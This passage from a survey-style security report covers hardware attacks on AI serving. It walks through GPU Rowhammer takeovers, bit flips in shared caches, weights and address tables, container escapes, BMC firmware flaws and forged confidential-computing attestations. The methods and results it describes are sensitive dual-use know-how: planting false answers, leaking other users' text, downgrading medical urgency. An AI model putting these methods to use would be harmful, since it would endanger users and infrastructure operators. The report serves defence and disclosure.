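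One sample is therefore not enough to judge every copy of a card, although it would be for a firmware flaw. Rowhammer depends on the memory chips, and a card's name may not reveal who made them. The team confirmed that its A6000 had Samsung memory but couldn't identify the maker for the rented cards. Among the cards that failed, the A5000 produced about five times as many flips per gigabyte as the A4500. To assess a fleet, a tester needs to sample it by memory supplier as well as by model.

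The failed attacks show that GPUThor, as it stood in 2026, did not work on those cards in the time available. An attacker can't expect the same method to work against an A30, and an operator can reasonably start by moving its most sensitive work off the four models known to be vulnerable. The failures are much weaker evidence that the other cards are immune. The team searched one gigabyte of memory on each, using a method built around the older cards' refresh defence. A different defence could have stopped that method but might not stop a better one.

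The A6000 results show that a test can find few or no errors on a vulnerable card. In 2026, GPUThor reran GPUHammer's method on the A6000 and found 22 bit flips in four banks, while its own method found 57,247 in a campaign of the same size. GPUThor's first run found no triple errors, but a later run with ECC on found the one that led to a takeover.

There are also physical reasons to doubt that server cards are immune to bit flips. *GPUHammer* reports that researchers with specialised test equipment had already flipped bits in HBM2 at around 20,000 activations. The weakest cells on the four vulnerable cards needed between 12,300 and 15,800, so HBM2 looks somewhat more resistant but not fundamentally different. One of GPUThor's two hardware discoveries, about repeated requests, also held on the A30 and L4. The remaining obstacle to flipping bits on those cards may be how their memory handles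 refreshes.

The server cards limit damage better. From the A100 onwards, they can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which would spare other customers from the repeated crashes. But their ECC is no stronger, so a silent triple error could still lead to a takeover if someone found a way to cause one. The team did not test the A100 or any card with HBM3, HBM3e or GDDR7, the memory on newer Nvidia hardware. TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* therefore overstates the finding when it reports that the technique remains practicable on the A100. Some of this newer memory has additional ECC inside the chip, which hides many flips, though researchers have beaten a similar arrangement in DDR5 computer memory.

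### Nvidia's second notice and the hardware fixes

Nvidia responded to GPUThor with a second notice in August 2026. The Next Web and TecnoAndroid date it to 21 August. Lin and colleagues give 25 August, but they were recording Nvidia's planned publication date in advance, so 21 August is more likely. OSG circulated its summary on 25 August, after the notice was published.

According to OSG, Nvidia still recommends ECC but no longer considers it sufficient alone. It also advises customers to turn on the IOMMU and check that it is working, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each card. For work that needs more assurance, it recommends its data-centre products, but that recommendation relies on the negative results and is subject to the same limits. The IOMMU advice is sound but incomplete, because the IOMMU blocks the double-error route but not the silent one.

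Nvidia did not assign GPUThor a CVE, the catalogue number that identifies a publicly known flaw. Vulnerability scanners that rely on CVEs will therefore not list it, so a company could get a clean result for its whole fleet and still have ECC off on every card. Someone would have to check the settings by hand or try the attack to find out. The team planned to release its code on 15 November 2026, which would make such a test easier for both defenders and attackers. As of Sims's report that spring, nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside a laboratory.

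A real fix requires new hardware. Stronger ECC such as Chipkill can correct several wrong bits at once, but it takes more memory and bandwidth than the current kind. Other options try to prevent the flips. Refresh management gives the memory extra time to recharge neighbouring rows when one row is too active. Per-row activation counting keeps a count for every row, so decoys can't overwhelm a limited list. The memory could also check page tables for tampering before the GPU uses them, which would make a flip there detectable however many bits it changed.

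Most of these ideas come from work on ordinary processors, and Lin and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured how much they would slow a GPU or how much storage they would need. Refresh management is already part of the GDDR6 and DDR5 standards, but Sims cites studies suggesting that processors with DDR5 had yet to adopt it. Some GDDR6X cards seem to use it, which is one possible reason GPUThor failed on them. The A6000 and related cards will never get it, so their owners have to rely on ECC, the IOMMU and close monitoring.

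## What a memory error does to a model's answers

GPUBreach and GPUThor used flipped bits to take over a machine. A flipped bit can also do harm without a takeover, by changing a number the model is using or an instruction in the software that runs it. Depending on the bit, the model may produce gibberish, give a wrong answer that looks normal, or answer correctly but a hundred times more slowly. Most researchers who study these effects change the stored value directly instead of carrying out the physical attack.

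### Fault injection and the 16 bits of a number

In fault injection, researchers send a model some requests and record its answers. They then use software to flip one bit in memory, as Rowhammer or a defective chip might, and send the same requests again to compare the answers. They usually make the model pick its most likely next token every time, so that the same request gives the same answer. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, first ran 60 trials without a flip. Every answer matched its earlier version token for token, so they could attribute later differences to the flips.

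What a flip does depends on which bit it hits. Many models store numbers in BF16, a format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa/128).

For 0.5, the sign is 0, the exponent is 126 and the mantissa is 0, which gives 2⁻¹ × 1. Three single flips change it as follows:

- Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5.
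- Flipping the top mantissa bit adds 64 to the mantissa, which gives 2⁻¹ × 1.5, or 0.75.
- Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, which gives 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

A model's memory holds many numbers like −0.5 and 0.75, and the model adds each one to many others. If an error changes one of them to another number of similar size, the total shifts only a little and the calculation continues. But if an error changes one to 1.7 × 10³⁸, that number is far larger than everything it is added to, and later steps can overflow to infinity or to "not a number", a code for an undefined result. The model then tends to repeat meaningless tokens, which a simple filter can detect.

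Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped all 16 bits in turn on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, with 150 trials for each bit. Four of them show the pattern:

| Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes | Average share of answers that changed | Trials that ended in gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.504 | 20% | 0 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 | 43% | 0 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | 46% | 0 |
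| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 92% | 127 |

At 13 of the 16 positions, only one of 1,950 trials ended in gibberish. The other changed answers read normally. For example, one flip changed the model's suggested labels for a picture of an atom from "Hydrogen" or "Helium" to "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". Both answers are fine, so the number of changed answers is a poor measure of harm.

### One flip in a shared prompt

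The flips in that experiment were in a cache that many users share. Most applications put a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, before every user's message. The popular serving program vLLM avoids reprocessing this prompt by storing the results in blocks of 16 tokens and keeping a single copy in GPU memory. Every request with the same system prompt reads that copy, and vLLM does not check it for damage. A flip there is a small common-cause failure. In the experiment, the effect was limited to requests that shared the prompt, but it showed no sign of fading over the next 100 requests.

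In a follow-up, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured how often the changed answers were wrong. They flipped either the top mantissa bit or the sign bit at 30 random places in the cached prompt, again on Qwen3-8B. The model wrote Python code, answered trivia and multiple-choice questions, and handled requests for medical advice that its system prompt told it to refuse. The main results cover 188,340 draws, each of which pairs one flip with one question. These are the rates for the top mantissa bit, and those for the sign bit were almost the same:

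| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Fraction of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 13% | 0.29% | 0.023 |
| Multiple choice | 64% | 3.8% | 0.060 |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% | 0.59 |

A trivia answer is only a few words long, so a change usually means a different answer, whereas code can change and still pass the tests because there are many ways to write the same function. Trivia answers rarely changed at all, so the 0.59 doesn't mean that trivia suffered most. A correct trivia answer was about as likely to become wrong as a correct piece of code, and a correct multiple-choice answer was about 12 times as likely to become wrong as either.

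The 0.59 is also probably too high. The scoring marked some correct answers wrong, such as "Tamar River" where the answer key had "Tamar", and the researchers got 0.47 when they read the answers themselves. The figure for code is imprecise because it is based on only 20 failures across four problems.

On the medical requests, the same bit caused 12 bad answers, all to two questions. The model began with the required refusal but then gave a medical opinion, for instance by linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow or sleeping position.

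The wrong answers looked ordinary because most were mistakes the model was already prone to make. Yamamoto and Matsuura asked the undamaged model each question 16 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. It answered 11% of the trivia questions wrong at least once, and all 204 trivia errors from the top mantissa bit were on those questions. On multiple choice, 627 of 659 errors were on questions the undamaged model had also answered wrong at least once. The wrong answers also kept the required format, except for 303 multiple-choice answers that lacked a closing marker, so a format check would flag only those 303.

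Comparing answers with earlier ones would not help much either. When the researchers changed only which requests the server processed together, 11% of the code answers changed, nearly as many as after a flip, but none became wrong.

For these reasons, Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached blocks instead of the outputs. The serving software would calculate a checksum, a short number derived from a block's contents, when it stores the block, and recalculate it before each use. If the two differ, it would discard the block and compute it again. In their earlier study, this method detected all 120 injected flips with no false alarms. Without the check, a flip would cause about 3,100 wrong answers over a million trivia requests that the model would otherwise answer correctly. With it, a flip could affect only one batch of requests, causing an expected 0.1 wrong answers in a batch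 of 32. The software would still use a corrupted block if the flip occurred between the check and the use.

The check's effect on speed is less certain. The tests showed no slowdown, but they sent one request at a time to a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, every check would have to copy about 2.25 MiB per block from the GPU. vLLM's maintainers declined the proposed patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments.

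### Flips in weights, addresses and program code

Three other studies flipped bits in different places. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) changed a model's weights. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) changed the addresses a model uses to find its cached text. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the program code that manages the model's work.

| Study | Models | Flips | What the attacker must know | Effect |
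|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues (weights) | Three, with 8 to 14 billion parameters | 3 to 14 | All the weights | Chosen false answers to chosen questions |
| Wang and colleagues (addresses) | Seven, with 1 to 9 billion | One table entry | The public serving set-up | One user's text leaks to another or alters their answer |
| Wang and colleagues (program code) | Four, with 4 to 8 billion | 1 | The public compiler code, but nothing about the model | Gibberish, or the right answer about 100 times more slowly |

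Guo and colleagues made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain by flipping four bits. They needed 32 flips to make it give invented names for both. Plausible errors therefore took fewer flips, and users are also less likely to notice them. The search excluded any flip that would push a weight outside the normal range for its layer, since enormous values can crash the model. The researchers describe the damage to other answers as slight, but the attacked model scored 48% on a trivia test, while a copy damaged by a different attack scored 68% on the same test. If those scores are comparable, a routine trivia test might have revealed the attack.

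BlockJack alters the table vLLM uses to track which memory blocks belong to which request, leaving the weights and cached text intact. A wrong entry makes the model read another user's text as part of the conversation. In one test, a user who asked about flu got advice on treating Stage 2 lung cancer, which was another user's diagnosis. The attack can also insert the attacker's text into another user's conversation. A user with crushing chest pain and a numb arm got an answer based on the attacker's mild pain after a meal. Across 248 medical scenarios, 5.2% to 41.1% of answers recommended less urgent care while still appearing to fit the question, depending on the model and the AI system used to judge the answers.

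The team also carried out BlockJack with real Rowhammer flips, on a one-billion-parameter model running on an ordinary processor. The leak worked in three of ten campaigns, and altering the answer worked in eight of ten. But the researchers made the attack easier by pausing the serving software while they hammered and using a privileged tool to put the table in a vulnerable spot. A checksum of each block's contents would probably miss this attack, because the model reads an undamaged block that belongs to someone else. This time vLLM's maintainers confirmed the flaw and proposed a patch that compares each table entry with a separate record before using it.

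JITterFlip targets serving software that compiles a model into faster code. A control program on the server's main processor decides when to reuse that code and when to send work to the GPU, and one flipped bit can reverse such a decision. If the program then skips work that the GPU should have done, the model produces gibberish. If it stops reusing the compiled code, the model gives the same answer but takes far longer. In Rowhammer attacks on memory without ECC, requests that had taken about a second took between 76 and 107 seconds, with identical output. Two defences that protect weights made no real difference, because the attack did not damage the weights.

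Some of these faults carry over from one model to another, which matters for systemic risk. Of the ten code flips that caused slowdowns, five worked on all four models because the models used the same compiler. Models can also share a weakness in their weights. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) took 64 bits that one search method had identified in Llama-2-7B and flipped them, one at a time, in three image-reading models built on it. Every flip cut accuracy by at least half. An attacker who studies one popular open model may therefore learn where to damage others built on it.

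### Chosen bits and small models

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can choose which bit to flip, and random flips do much less. The JITterFlip team tested three random sets of 20 decisions in the control code and found no harmful ones. Its own search produced two lists of 20, in which it found 5 decisions that caused gibberish and 10 that caused slowdowns. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected random faults into the GPU's calculations and found that one fault led to abnormal behaviour in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of causing abnormal behaviour, eight would cause it in 1 − 0.783⁸, or 86%, of runs, so the faults don't seem to make one another much worse.

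A random flip would be unlikely to hit the shared prompt. The test prompt filled six blocks, or about 13.5 MiB, so on a card with 48 GB of memory, a flip at a random place would land there about once in 3,500 tries. A longer prompt would be a bigger target, but an attacker who relied on thousands of random flips would probably damage much else first and reveal the attack. Yamamoto and Matsuura acknowledge that nobody has yet placed a physical flip in a long-lived shared block, so their results show how bad a successful flip would be but not how likely one is.

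Attacks on weights also usually require a copy of the model. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) makes the common assumption that the attacker downloads the public weights and finds the critical bits offline. That is realistic for open models, but not for a company that keeps its weights secret. BlockJack and JITterFlip don't require a copy of the model, though the attacker still needs to know which serving software the company uses.

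The models in these studies are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which run across many chips. Evidence is mixed on whether larger models withstand memory errors better. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, found smaller models more fragile, but Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the three language models that Wang, Larson and colleagues tested, was the least vulnerable. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, studied larger models, with 16 to 80 billion parameters, and used bit flips to make their answers unnecessarily long, which raises the bills of customers who pay by the token.

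The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number format. Many operators store weights as 8-bit integers, which can only range from −128 to 127 before scaling, so flipping one bit of a weight cannot make it enormous. This makes the most noticeable kind of BF16 error much less likely, although Guo and colleagues' attack worked in both formats.

### Why output tests miss these faults

A company that red-teams a model before release usually tests an undamaged copy. A bit flip in one server's cache or address table happens later and may be gone after a restart, so the company could repeat its tests on another server and find nothing.

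Testing the damaged server might not help either. If a tester's requests use a different system prompt, the server reads different blocks. In 120 of Yamamoto and Matsuura's trials, such requests got exactly the same answers as before the flip. Even with the right prompt, the effect on a score can be tiny. Qwen3-8B answered about 430 of every 1,000 trivia questions correctly, and a flip would make one or two of those answers wrong on average. By chance alone, the number of correct answers would typically vary by about 15 from one set of 1,000 questions to another.

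A model's behaviour can also change with little loss of accuracy. Wang, Larson and colleagues found at least 14 single flips in Llama-2-7B that each made the model choose the same option for more than half of a set of multiple-choice questions, yet its accuracy fell by less than a tenth. A tester who counted how often it chose each option would have had a better chance of noticing. The JITterFlip slowdown causes no errors in the output, so a tester can detect the fault only from the response time.

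With the operator's permission, red teams can use fault injection to test the defences. They flip a bit in a cached block, an address table or the control code of a test server, and see whether anything raises an alarm before a user gets the answer.

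## Expert reviews of firmware, isolation and confidential computing

Unlike Rowhammer, which exploits the physics of memory, many weaknesses in AI infrastructure are ordinary mistakes in code or design. Specialists find them by reading a product's source code, reverse-engineering its firmware or attacking a machine they own. Manufacturers invite some of these specialists and share confidential material with them, while others work with what anyone can buy or download. Together, these specialists have examined the software that keeps tenants apart, the BMCs that control servers, and confidential computing, which is supposed to protect a customer's work even from the company that runs the machine.

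### Leftover data and container escapes

A GPU gives each group of its cores a small, fast working area called local memory, where a program keeps intermediate results. Tyler Sorensen of the security company Trail of Bits discovered that on some GPUs those results stayed there after the program finished, and the next program could read them. The company's *LeftoverLocals* (2024) demonstrates an attack on another user's chatbot, in which the attacker only had to run a program on the same AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. The program recovered about 5.5 MB each time the chatbot's model sent work to the GPU, or 181 MB over one question, which was enough to reconstruct the answer accurately.

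CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws, names AMD, Apple and Qualcomm as affected, and notes that the testers did not observe the problem on Nvidia devices. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), an entry in a Spanish government database, also lists AMD's MI300X, a data-centre accelerator, so the flaw extended beyond phones and gaming cards. Repairs were slow, and six months after the disclosure Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) still marked the fix as deferred in every release it listed. AMD planned a new operating mode to prevent the leak.

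In 2025 researchers found a more serious failure of separation in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, the software that lets a program inside a container use an Nvidia GPU. When a container starts, the toolkit runs set-up steps, called hooks, with more privileges than the container has. According to *NVIDIAScape*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, a mistake in how the toolkit handled these hooks let a malicious container take full control of the host with a three-line exploit. The Hacker News (2025) gave the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10. Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025). MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the public record of the flaw, showed no known attacks as of 18 July 2025.

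Wiz called the flaw a systemic risk because the toolkit is part of so many AI services. Wiz sells protection against such flaws and so has a reason to overstate them, but the argument is sound. Rival cloud companies that share no buildings, staff or customers may still run the same toolkit, which makes it a coupling factor between them. An attacker could rent a GPU from each of ten vulnerable providers and use the same malicious container on all of them.

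However, each escape gives the attacker only one host and whatever that host can reach, and the damage would not spread further by itself. A provider can limit the harm more by putting each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), because an escape then leads only to a machine running that customer's own work.

### Baseboard management controllers

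Server makers often buy their BMC firmware from a specialist supplier. One of the largest is American Megatrends (AMI), whose MegaRAC software runs in millions of devices, according to *BMC&C* by the firmware security company Eclypsium. Earlier MegaRAC flaws affected products from Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Lenovo and Nvidia, among others, according to the security company Greenbone.

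Nvidia's offensive research team examined this firmware while testing the company's own hardware and presented the results in August 2023 (DEF CON, *Breaking BMC*, 2023). The team had no source code, so it reverse-engineered a copy of the firmware. It found 18 flaws and wrote working attacks for nine. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes several basic errors. The firmware compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so its response time revealed how much of a guess was right. It encrypted stored passwords but kept the keys next to them. Another flaw let an attacker run code without logging in, and the firmware lacked standard protections that would have made this harder, such as random arrangement of memory.

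The team then moved from the BMC to the server. It used the BMC's remote screen and keyboard to change the start-up settings and gain control of the operating system without a password. It also wrote directly to the chip that holds the server's start-up firmware and turned off Secure Boot, which checks that start-up software is genuine.

Malicious BMC firmware survives when the operating system is reinstalled because it sits on a separate chip, and it can then tamper with the new system during startup. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that when cloud companies rent out whole servers, malicious BMC firmware that one customer installed could remain on the server after the next customer took over.

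An intruder can also spread to other servers over the management network, since an attack that works on one BMC works on every other BMC with the same firmware. Ordinary security software runs on the servers and does not detect activity on the BMCs.

AMI fixed the flaws that Nvidia reported, and Nvidia issued its own public notices so that its customers could act before AMI finished its usual process. But reviewers kept finding more flaws. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, the third part of a series that began in December 2022, described a way to bypass the MegaRAC login remotely. This flaw, CVE-2024-54085, has the maximum severity score of 10. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* dates the flaw's disclosure to 11 March 2025. AMI released a fix the same day, and HPE and Lenovo soon had updates for their own servers.

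On 25 June, 106 days later, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline to apply the fix or stop using the product. Attackers did use what the testers had found, which partly answers the objection that testers look in places attackers ignore. The case also shows the danger of disclosure, because the attackers may have learned of the flaw from the announcement.

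Two companies had already published reviews of MegaRAC by then. They may have missed the login bypass, or AMI may have introduced it in a later version. Keeping the source code secret did not give AMI much protection. Conference slides from Black Hat (2026) list a 2021 leak of the MegaRAC source, in a breach by the ransomware group RansomExx, so some criminals may have had better access than Nvidia's reviewers.

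### Confidential computing and its physical limits

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory of a customer's virtual machine and stops the operator's software from reading it. Before sending any secrets, such as a model's weights, the customer asks for an attestation, which is a signed report of what is running. The chip calculates fingerprints of its firmware and the customer's software, then signs them with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the fingerprints match the expected ones and the signature is valid, the customer concludes that a genuine chip is running the right software.

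Intel's confidential computing technology for virtual machines is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia extended the idea to GPUs with the H100, which encrypts data moving between the main processor and the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the NVLink connections between GPUs, and that the later B100 encrypts both. The GPU's protection also depends on the main processor's, since the customer's software and data start out there.

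These confidential computing systems can prevent theft and tampering, but none of them protects against an outage, because the operator can always refuse to run the work.

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption used in confidential computing. As long as the key stays the same, server processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic can't read it directly but can recognise when a value repeats. If only a few values are possible, the watcher can build a dictionary that matches each encrypted form to its meaning. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel's earlier technology for personal computers resisted such attacks because it varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave this up to increase protected memory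 from 512 MB to 1 TB.

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory type | What the interposer does | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses, so that the attacker can reach protected memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 |

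The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where some of the paper's authors work. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and defenders had cited that expense to argue that the risk was small. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

TEE.fail's main target was the key that makes attestation trustworthy. When an Intel processor signs something, it reads entries from a table, and the secret key determines which ones. The team learned what each entry looked like when encrypted, then watched which entries the processor read, and could recover the key from a single signature. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system, which an operator normally does. The attack takes about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*,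 a forum post by an engineer who works with these systems, and three minutes according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

With the key, the team could sign false reports about any software, and these passed as coming from a fully updated machine. The team ran AI workloads with no protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer. The false report from the processor was enough, so the team did not have to attack the GPU's own memory.

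### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on the other two attacks. Intel also told the researchers that no update could change how existing processors encrypt memory, so the weakness is permanent in those processors.

This is a reasonable position for a well-guarded data centre, where an outsider would have to get past guards and biometric locks, open a server and fit the device unnoticed. But SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM team was thinking of people such as rogue cloud employees, technicians, police, or someone who tampers with memory modules before delivery. Many customers also choose confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator, who has the easiest physical access of all.

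An attacker can also use a stolen key far from the machine it came from. Every chip has its own key, so one theft exposes only one chip's identity. But Keysight (2025) points out that a customer who receives a signed report cannot know whether the signing key was stolen. An attacker who owns a single server in a basement could use its key to pose as a protected machine to any customer who accepts every genuine Intel chip. Google's guards would not help such a customer. According to the forum post, Google's attestations for Intel and AMD virtual machines did not prove that the machine was in a Google building.

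The practical defence is for customers to accept only chips they know are in secure places. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to do this. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for particular machines, and Intel has published a similar scheme in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a given chip. These measures help against outsiders, but they require customers to trust the operator again.

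In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which an AMD EPYC "Milan" processor derives its attestation keys. The attack did not need physical access. It assumed an attacker who controls the host's software, the kind of attacker that confidential computing is designed to resist.

AMD had designed those keys so that an attacker who broke old firmware could not pretend to be running new firmware. The chip starts with a root secret and applies a one-way function H repeatedly, where a one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. In simplified form,

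s₂₅₅ = root secret, and sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ).

Firmware version 5 receives s₅, from which it can calculate s₄, s₃ and so on, but not s₆. An attacker who takes over version 5 can therefore forge reports for version 5 and earlier, but cannot fool a customer who insists on version 6. This protection depends on nobody learning the root secret, because anyone who has it can calculate the whole chain.

The root secret sits in 256 fuses in the chip. AMD had blocked software from reading them but had not properly blocked writing. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so writing a 1 alters the chip's keys only if the bit was previously 0. Shen and Qin could therefore work out the bits one at a time by writing a 1 to each and checking whether the keys changed. They got the necessary access through a flaw in how the chip's start-up code decrypts firmware, which let them run their own firmware. AMD had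 disclosed that flaw in 2021 without technical details. An attacker with the root secret can claim to be running any firmware version, including the newest.

Shen and Qin demonstrated this on the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, and their results don't show that later generations are vulnerable. They reported the first part of the attack to AMD on 6 January 2026, and AMD published a notice in May. The start-up code at fault is permanently built into the chip, and several of the defences Shen and Qin propose require hardware changes. In 2021 other researchers obtained the same kind of secret through a physical attack that disturbed the processor's voltage. A manufacturer that dismisses a physical attack as out of scope may therefore overlook a target that software can also reach.

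### Reviews by invitation

Google has reviewed Intel's TDX twice, with Intel's cooperation. Google's cloud division and its vulnerability research team, Project Zero, examined the source code of the first version before that version was released and confirmed ten flaws (Google Project Zero, 2023). Microsoft and Intel later reviewed version 1.5, and Intel's report on that review lists six flaws. In 2025 Google examined version 1.5 again, using both the source code and a machine that could run it. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes five more flaws. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the five-month project, adds 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and suggestions.

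The worst flaw allowed a dishonest operator to take over a customer's protected virtual machine while moving it between servers. Each virtual machine has a debug setting that, when on, gives the operator full access to its memory, and TDX refuses to import a machine with that setting on. But the operator can interrupt an import before it finishes. During the interruption, the operator could ask TDX to create a new virtual machine in the same place, with debugging on and one other setting deliberately invalid. TDX rejected the request because of the invalid setting, but only after switching debugging on, and it did not switch it off again. The import then resumed without rechecking the debug setting.

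The reviewers traced this to how two functions interacted. The import function checked each setting as it arrived, and the creation function rejected invalid requests, but neither accounted for the other. Source code makes such a flaw much easier to find, because without it a reviewer would have had to guess that a rejected request left something behind. Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state that blocks the creation function once an import has begun.

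The live machine helped the team rule out possible vulnerabilities. Two of the suspicious code patterns the team had found with help from Google's Gemini model looked as if they might leak memory the way Spectre does. The team wrote an attack for one, but it failed, and Intel then confirmed that the processor stops the leak at that point.

Intel released fixes for all five flaws between September and December 2025, and the companies disclosed the flaws together on 10 February 2026. The delay gave cloud companies time to test the fixes before installing them widely. Google reported that its customers had never been exposed to the worst flaw, because it had not enabled the feature for moving protected virtual machines.

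Even with this much access, the reviewers did not have the source code for MCHECK, which checks the platform's configuration, and they excluded attacks based on observing a virtual machine's pattern of memory use. Two months after the disclosure, researchers from Google and two other institutions published an attack of roughly that kind. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) summarises their claim that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from cache behaviour and timing, and says customers can prevent this by following Intel's guidelines when they write their software.

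AMD's firmware has had similar scrutiny. Shen and Qin report that Google and AMD found multiple flaws in a joint audit before SEV-SNP was released. After AMD published part of the source code in 2023, an independent researcher, Tom Dohrmann, found more, including typing errors and inadequate input checks. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google discovered in 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure method to check signatures on microcode, the processor's updatable internal instructions. Yet the root secret that Shen and Qin extracted depended on fuse protections that AMD does not document publicly.

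### Closed designs compared with open ones

Nvidia's GPU protection is harder to examine because most of it is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University (2025), pieces together how the H100 works from patents, public talks, the open parts of the driver and the messages between components. The team found that the processor and GPU encrypt the commands they exchange but leave much of the accompanying information readable, such as where each message queue begins and ends. A hostile host could use this to track activity and possibly to reorder or repeat commands. The team reported its findings to Nvidia.

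The team also scanned the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that software uses to configure the chip. In protected mode, 99.78% of the locations returned zero, which suggests that the protection hides most of them. But 1,042 returned other values, and without documentation the team could not tell whether those were harmless. It also could not determine how well the data that ordinary GPU programs exchange with the chip is protected. GPUBreach later exploited flaws in Nvidia's driver, so the software around a GPU is also worth reviewing in this way.

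| Review | What the reviewers had | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA on AMI's BMC firmware | A copy of the firmware | 18 flaws |
| Gu and colleagues on the Nvidia H100 | A running machine, patents and part of the driver source | Readable metadata and timing leaks |
| Shen and Qin on AMD's Milan | A server, and firmware they took apart themselves | A way to extract the root secret |
| Google Project Zero on TDX 1.0 | Source code before release | 10 flaws |
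| Swidowski and colleagues on TDX 1.5 | Source code, a running machine and help from Intel | 5 flaws and 35 lesser problems |

The table is not evidence that reviewers find more without source code, because AMI's firmware lacked basic protections and so had more to find, and Intel's code had already been reviewed by others. Access to source code seems to affect the kind of finding more than the number. Reviewers with source code found subtle interactions and could suggest exact repairs, which they did before the release in the 2023 review. Reviewers without it spent much of their effort working out how the product worked, but they also chose their own targets. For example, university teams attacked the memory bus even though the manufacturers had declared it out of scope.

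A bug bounty invites many outsiders to look for flaws at once. In 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered rewards for breaking experimental processors it had funded, which were designed to block whole classes of software attack. More than 500 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on them and reported ten valid flaws. Most of the critical flaws came from interactions between the hardware, firmware and operating system, which a review of any one layer could miss. Because the processors were prototypes, the result is only weak evidence about the chips in today's data centres.

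Counts of reported vulnerabilities are poor evidence about which product is safer. Intel (2026) advertises a comparison of its own choosing, in which AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. AMD's firmware may be worse, but people may also have searched it more thoroughly, or AMD may have reported more of what they found.

Published reviews probably make expert testing look more productive than it is, because a team that spends months on a product and finds nothing has little to present at a conference. Swidowski and colleagues are unusual in describing ideas that failed. For example, they considered making TDX reuse a counter that protects exported memory, but calculated that this would take about 2,285 years. More results like that would help operators decide what to test next.

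A review also applies only to the version that the reviewers saw. TDX 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0, and one of the new features introduced the flaw in moving virtual machines. In 2023, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, started a scheme in which approved security companies review a manufacturer's firmware and publish a short report with a fingerprint of the exact version they examined. Operators can compare this fingerprint with the firmware on their own servers to check whether the review covers it, although a match doesn't rule out flaws that the reviewers missed.

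## Simulations and bench tests of power and cooling

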